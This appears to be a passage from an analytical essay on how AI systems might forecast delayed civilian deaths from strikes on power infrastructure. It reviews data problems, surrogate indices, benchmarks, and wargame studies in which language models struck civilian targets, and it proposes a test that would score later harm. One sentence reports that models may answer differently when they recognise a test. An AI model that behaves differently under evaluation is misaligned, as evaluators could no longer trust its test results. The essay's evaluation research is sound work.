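A system that only forecasts harm still has to learn from what happened after earlier attacks, and it would have few examples. The staff would have to wait six months to find out whether a forecast for the substation was right, and many armed forces never collect the figures. If one force did follow up 20 similar strikes, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that none of them caused one. A system trained on those records would then have no example of an epidemic, the outcome that accounts for 60 of the 102 expected deaths.

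### Late and one-sided records

The latest case counts in an outbreak are too low because clinics report late. If clinics have reported only 60 per cent of this week's cases, a count of 60 means about 100 actual cases. A system trained on uncorrected counts would learn that outbreaks are always declining. Nishiura, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2017), in *Transmission dynamics of cholera in Yemen, 2017*, corrected for this using the successive weekly revisions of Yemen's case counts.

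Such corrections cannot supply the outcomes of strikes that never took place. Suppose commanders consider attacking 100 substations and reject 30 because the cities they serve already have cholera. The records then cover only the other 70 attacks, and a system trained on them learns that power cuts rarely lead to cholera. It will forecast too few deaths for the cities where the commanders were right to reject an attack.

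*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) addresses a related problem in which a forecast influences the event it depends on. The paper distinguishes forecasts whose conditions occur, which people can check, from those whose conditions never occur. If a system wrongly forecasts that a strike would kill 600 people and the commander cancels it, nobody will discover the mistake.

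Developers can add records of power cuts caused by storms, earthquakes or worn-out equipment. These are more plentiful than records of wartime power cuts, and no attacker chose which cities lost power. But after a storm, engineers can usually reach the damage safely and clinics stay open, so a similar power cut may kill fewer people than it would in a war.

### Early measurements in place of later deaths

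Developers can also train a system on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the later one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, distinguishes a proxy metric, which is a single short-run measurement, from a surrogate index, which predicts the long-run outcome from one or more of them. Athey and colleagues developed the index for experiments that end before the outcome of interest arrives. For the substation it would be:

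surrogate index = expected deaths by day 180, given the early measurements and the city's condition before the strike

An analyst would first use cities that recorded deaths after their water supply failed to estimate how the early measurements relate to deaths. The analyst would then apply that relationship to cities where only the early measurements exist, which gives each city an index of predicted deaths. The estimated effect of a strike is the average index for the attacked cities minus the average for similar cities that were not attacked.

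*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. First, the comparison between treated and untreated cases must be fair, which is easier to ensure in an experiment than in a war. Second, the early measurements must capture the strike's whole effect on deaths, so that once an analyst knows them and the city's earlier condition, knowing whether there was a strike does not improve the prediction. Third, the relationship between early measurements and deaths must be the same in both datasets, which is doubtful if one comes from storms.

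The second assumption fails if cholera is spreading by the time engineers restore the water. Suppose two cities lose their pumps and both are back to 100 litres per person on day 14. One has no cholera, and 10 people later die. In the other, infected people go on infecting their families, and 600 die. An index based only on litres of water on day 30 would predict the same number of deaths for both cities.

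Adding weekly cholera tests would separate the two. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that the assumption becomes easier to defend as analysts include more early measurements. It also describes the "surrogate paradox", in which the early measurement improves while the later outcome gets worse. The donkey carts in White Nile State could have caused this paradox, because they gave people more water but may also have spread cholera.

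A surrogate index can work well where the data are complete. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a commercial case in which, after the first month, estimates from such an index became indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers to target by their revenue in the first one to six months, without converting it into a long-term prediction, did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. Checking the index required the company's revenue records, and a military force that never counts later deaths has no equivalent data.

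Satellite readings of light at night are another possible early measurement. Tarnas and colleagues found a sharp fall in light that coincided with the start of aerial attacks in 18 of 21 Yemeni governorates, but in only 14 of 27 Ukrainian regions. In ten of the Yemeni governorates, light did not reach its lowest point until 9 to 11 months after the attacks began. An index based on the first three months would have missed much of the loss.

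### What will happen and what an attack would change

A commander needs to know how many more people will die if the attack goes ahead. A system can be bad at estimating this even if it is good at predicting total deaths, which is what a health ministry needs to plan hospital beds.

Suppose that, over six months, cities with bombed substations had 300 more deaths than other cities. But the bombed cities were closer to the front, where fighting and closed clinics would have caused 200 of those deaths anyway. A system that has learned this pattern may forecast total deaths accurately, but it would estimate that a strike adds 300 deaths when the true figure is 100.

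Real data on hunger show the same gap between the inputs that help a model predict a food crisis and those that appear to cause one. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) found that the level of food prices was the most useful input for prediction, but they detected no effect from it on the chance of a crisis three months later. Conflict events were among the least useful inputs for prediction, yet an unusually violent month raised the chance of a crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database.

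To estimate those effects, they compared violent months with other months in the same district and adjusted for the weather and other differences. This works only if they have not overlooked a common cause of the shock and the crisis. They calculated that a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the effects away. It would need to be associated with both by a risk ratio of 1.2 to 1.4 under one classification of food crises, or 1.5 to 2.0 under another. The estimates also concern violent months in general, so a commander can't use them to predict what one strike on a power station would do.

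Many general-purpose forecasting models make this mistake easy because they let the user enter a future value for an input, such as hours of electricity, and see the forecast change. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested four such models on artificial data with known effects. All four reproduced the association in the data rather than the effect of changing the input. In two physical systems with randomly adjusted controls, pretrained models underestimated the response by a factor of two to five.

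Bai also found that two of the models already held much of the information about the true effects internally but did not use it in their forecasts. A few minutes of further training on 3,000 artificial series that included interventions closed up to 83 per cent of the gap. Developers could try the same with simulated power cuts, though a city is much harder to simulate than the systems in Bai's tests.

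Simulation is also the main way to score such forecasts. A real city either loses its pumps or keeps them, so nobody can observe both outcomes. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) therefore uses simulators with known rules, which make it possible to calculate the effect of any change exactly. However, a high score shows only that a system agrees with the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the water people would buy from donkey carts, a system that also leaves it out will lose no marks.

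### How well machines forecast food crises and cholera

Machefer and colleagues assembled monthly data from 80 countries between 2007 and 2024, covering weather, crops, prices, conflict, displacement and earlier hunger. They trained models to forecast three, six and nine months ahead whether a district would be in a food crisis, meaning phase 3 or worse on a five-phase scale that ends in famine. Accuracy changed little between the three-month and nine-month forecasts.

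The Brier score measures forecast error as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a crisis and 0 for none. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25. In districts whose status changed during the study, the best model scored 0.16 on one official classification and 0.14 on the other.

The models did much worse at forecasting emergencies (phase 4 or above) and deterioration into a crisis, the outcomes that matter most after an attack. In half the test periods, these outcomes made up less than 5 per cent of cases, so the models had few examples to learn from, and famine is even rarer.

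A model can also score highly partly because crises are common in the test data. On a measure of how well a model identifies crises without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.963 for Afghanistan under one classification. But 90.7 per cent of the Afghan cases were crises, so random guessing would have scored about 0.91. Under the other classification, crises made up 29.3 per cent of cases and the model scored 0.404. In Nigeria it scored only 0.429, despite more than 11,000 test cases.

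Machefer and colleagues showed that their best models beat a simple forecast in which each district stays as it was at the last assessment, but they did not compare the models with the projections that specialists already publish three to six months ahead. They scored the models against expert classifications, so the scores can't show that a model measures hunger better than the experts do.

Conflict can cut off data when forecasters most need them. In one test, removing the previous hunger assessment from the inputs lowered one measure of accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, but by no more than 7 for models designed to handle missing data. This is encouraging, but the test excluded records missing more than a fifth of their inputs. It also couldn't cover besieged districts that were never assessed, because forecasts can only be scored against a later assessment.

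Machefer and colleagues entered zero where the conflict databases had no reported events and where displacement figures were missing. A district that can't report attacks because its telephone network is down could therefore look peaceful in the model's data.

Cholera forecasts have shorter lead times. *Combating cholera by building predictive capabilities for pathogenic Vibrio cholerae in Yemen* reports 72 per cent accuracy at least four weeks ahead. That is enough time for an aid agency to send chlorine, but the commander needs a six-month forecast. The accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how often the risk was high. If it was high 70 per cent of the time, always predicting high risk would be almost as accurate.

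In July 2017 Nishiura and colleagues forecast a total of about 791,000 cases for Yemen's epidemic, with a 95 per cent interval from 700,000 to 914,000. Yemen had reported more than 2.1 million cases by the end of 2019. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap between them is not a fair measure of the 2017 forecast's error. The forecast used a curve that rises once and then levels off, so its interval reflected uncertainty about the size of a single wave but not the chance that the war would cause more waves.

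### AI forecasters against people

On questions about current events, AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 60 per cent, a 0.26-point gap would put the programs at about 59.8 per cent. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which would have put them at about 49 per cent. The summer 2026 gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual program.

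A second contest had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

This skill may not carry over to the substation. Contest questions usually concern public events in the news, and most resolve within months. Little of what matters about the city's pumps is in the news. Contest organisers also write the questions for forecasters, but a targeting team may never think to ask about the pumps, and then skill at answering questions won't help.

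The commander's question is also conditional, since it concerns what would happen if the strike went ahead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on conditional questions, using simulated worlds that the researchers could replay 1,000 times. One world simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people. The models read a report on the first 20 days and forecast new infections by day 40 and day 60, with and without a vaccination campaign.

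All 23 models that answered every vaccination question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. For the substation, the staff would probably do better to use a language model to gather the inputs and an epidemic model to do the calculation.

Lee and colleagues had models forecast events in a strategy game, then told them a fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, the models revised in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but often too far or not far enough. On average, the revisions barely improved the forecasts. A commander who already knows that losing the pumps is bad for health needs to know how large the effect will be. In a small pilot for an earlier version, *ForecastBench-Sim*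 (2026), telling Claude Opus 4.5 about a change of government made its forecasts much worse, while adding a meaningless condition made almost no difference.

The models overestimated the chance of rare events and underestimated large numbers. In a city-building game, they gave rare events an average probability of between 5 and 30 per cent, when the true average was 1.5 per cent. When they forecast quantities far ahead in the strategy game, the result exceeded their 75th percentile 56 per cent of the time, when it should have done so only 25 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same underestimation in forecasts of past measles cases in the United States. A system with both faults might exaggerate the chance of an epidemic in the substation city and underestimate how many people it would kill.

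Lee and colleagues' results are a reason to test a particular system on conditional questions. They don't establish the limit of what AI can do, because the team ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and more capable models generally did better.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have also tested which targets language models choose. Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war between invented countries for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In each, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally among military, dual-use and civilian targets.

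| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average harm score of the dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These models are now old, and Drinkall acknowledges that listing so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. There was also no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether officers would have chosen better.

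The harm score can miss delayed deaths. Drinkall gives an attack on an electric power facility a value of 10 deaths, the rounded average of the 18, 8 and 5 civilian deaths that a conflict database recorded for three real attacks. People who died weeks later for lack of clean water would not normally appear in such a record. A railway station has a value of 30, so a model could improve its score by attacking power facilities instead of railway stations, even if many more people died as a result.

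Newer tests focus more on the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, including dilemmas about dual-use infrastructure. Its four main measures are tactical quality, legal compliance, whether the model names the relevant legal constraints, and decision time. Small models designed to run on equipment in the field broke legal constraints at rates approaching 70 per cent. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on military doctrine, measuring accuracy and refusals.

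None of these three tests scores later deaths separately, so a model could do well on all of them without accounting for what a substation supplies.

### A test that would score later harm

A better test would use pairs of options that differ only in their later harm. For example, two ways of disabling a headquarters might offer the same military advantage and each kill 2 people at the site. One would cut power to the city's pumps and lead to an average of 102 later deaths, while the other would lead to 5. The standard estimate would rate them as equal. Researchers would give the model each scenario in three versions:

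| Later harm | What the file contains | Main measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | A forecast of later deaths for each option | How often the model recommends the less harmful option | More than 1 error in 100 |
| Implied | The link to the pumps, the size of the tanks and current cholera cases | Whether the model's 80 per cent range for later deaths fits the simulated results | The range contains fewer than 70 per cent of them |
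| Left to discover | The site and its military role, with other facts available on request | How often the model finds the link before making a recommendation | Less often than planners working with an engineer |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and researchers should set them before they see any results. Comparing the versions would show where a model goes wrong. If it does well when the file states the deaths but badly when it has to find the link itself, it needs better access to data or needs to investigate more thoroughly. If it chooses the deadlier option even when the file states the deaths, more data will not help.

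Another set of scenarios would measure how much weight the model gives to later deaths. One option would kill 20 people on the day of the attack, and the other would certainly kill a larger or smaller number in the third month. Researchers would raise the second number until the model changed its recommendation. A change at about 20 would mean the model weighs the deaths equally, while a change only at 40 would mean it counts a later death as half an immediate one. A change only above 22 should count as failure, because the deaths are certain and the delay is the only difference.

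Some scenarios should include a substation that supplies nothing important to civilians. Otherwise, a model could pass by warning about water every time. Researchers should also limit how many questions a model may ask, and count refusals separately so that a model can't pass by never recommending anything.

Researchers could obtain the correct answers by simulating each city 1,000 times with the strike and 1,000 times without it. They should use two simulators built by separate teams, so that a model can't pass by learning one team's mistakes. A few scenarios could come from real attacks with good records. Li and colleagues discarded historical scenarios that models appeared to have memorised, and these scenarios would need the same check.

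Scoring epidemic forecasts by squared error can favour a model that practically rules out an epidemic. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent, and one model forecasts 30 per cent while another forecasts 0.1 per cent. The first has a squared error of 0.04 and the second only about 0.01, so the second scores better. Lee and colleagues use a logarithmic measure for rare events. On that measure, the first model loses about 0.17 bits and the second about 0.53, so the first ranks higher, as it should for a commander who must not overlook 600 deaths.

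Drinkall found that harm rose over successive turns, which is a reason to include sequences of decisions as well as single ones. Some sequences should consist of strikes that would each leave the water supply unharmed but would damage it together. Researchers should also present some scenarios as routine staff work. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates that a model's answers in an obvious test may be a poor guide to its answers in actual use.

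Experienced planners should work through the same files, with the same time limit and the same facts available on request. Some would work alone, some with a water engineer and a public health doctor, and some with the AI. The AI should be judged mainly against the second group, because officers working alone might rely on the standard estimate of 2 deaths, and beating them would prove little. If the planners with specialists did better than the planners with AI, the force should hire specialists. If planners made deadlier choices with the AI than without it, the system would have failed, even if it did well by itself.

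Even a model that passed with no errors in 300 scenarios could have a true error rate of about 1 per cent. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, that rate would produce a mistake about every six days, assuming again that one target in 20 supplies a civilian service.

The remaining check is to compare forecasts with real outcomes. A force can record forecasts of deaths from power cuts it did not cause, such as those from storms or other countries' wars, and compare them with the deaths six months later. It shouldn't hide forecasts for its own strikes to keep them from influencing the results, because a commander needs to see a forecast of 600 deaths before approving the attack.
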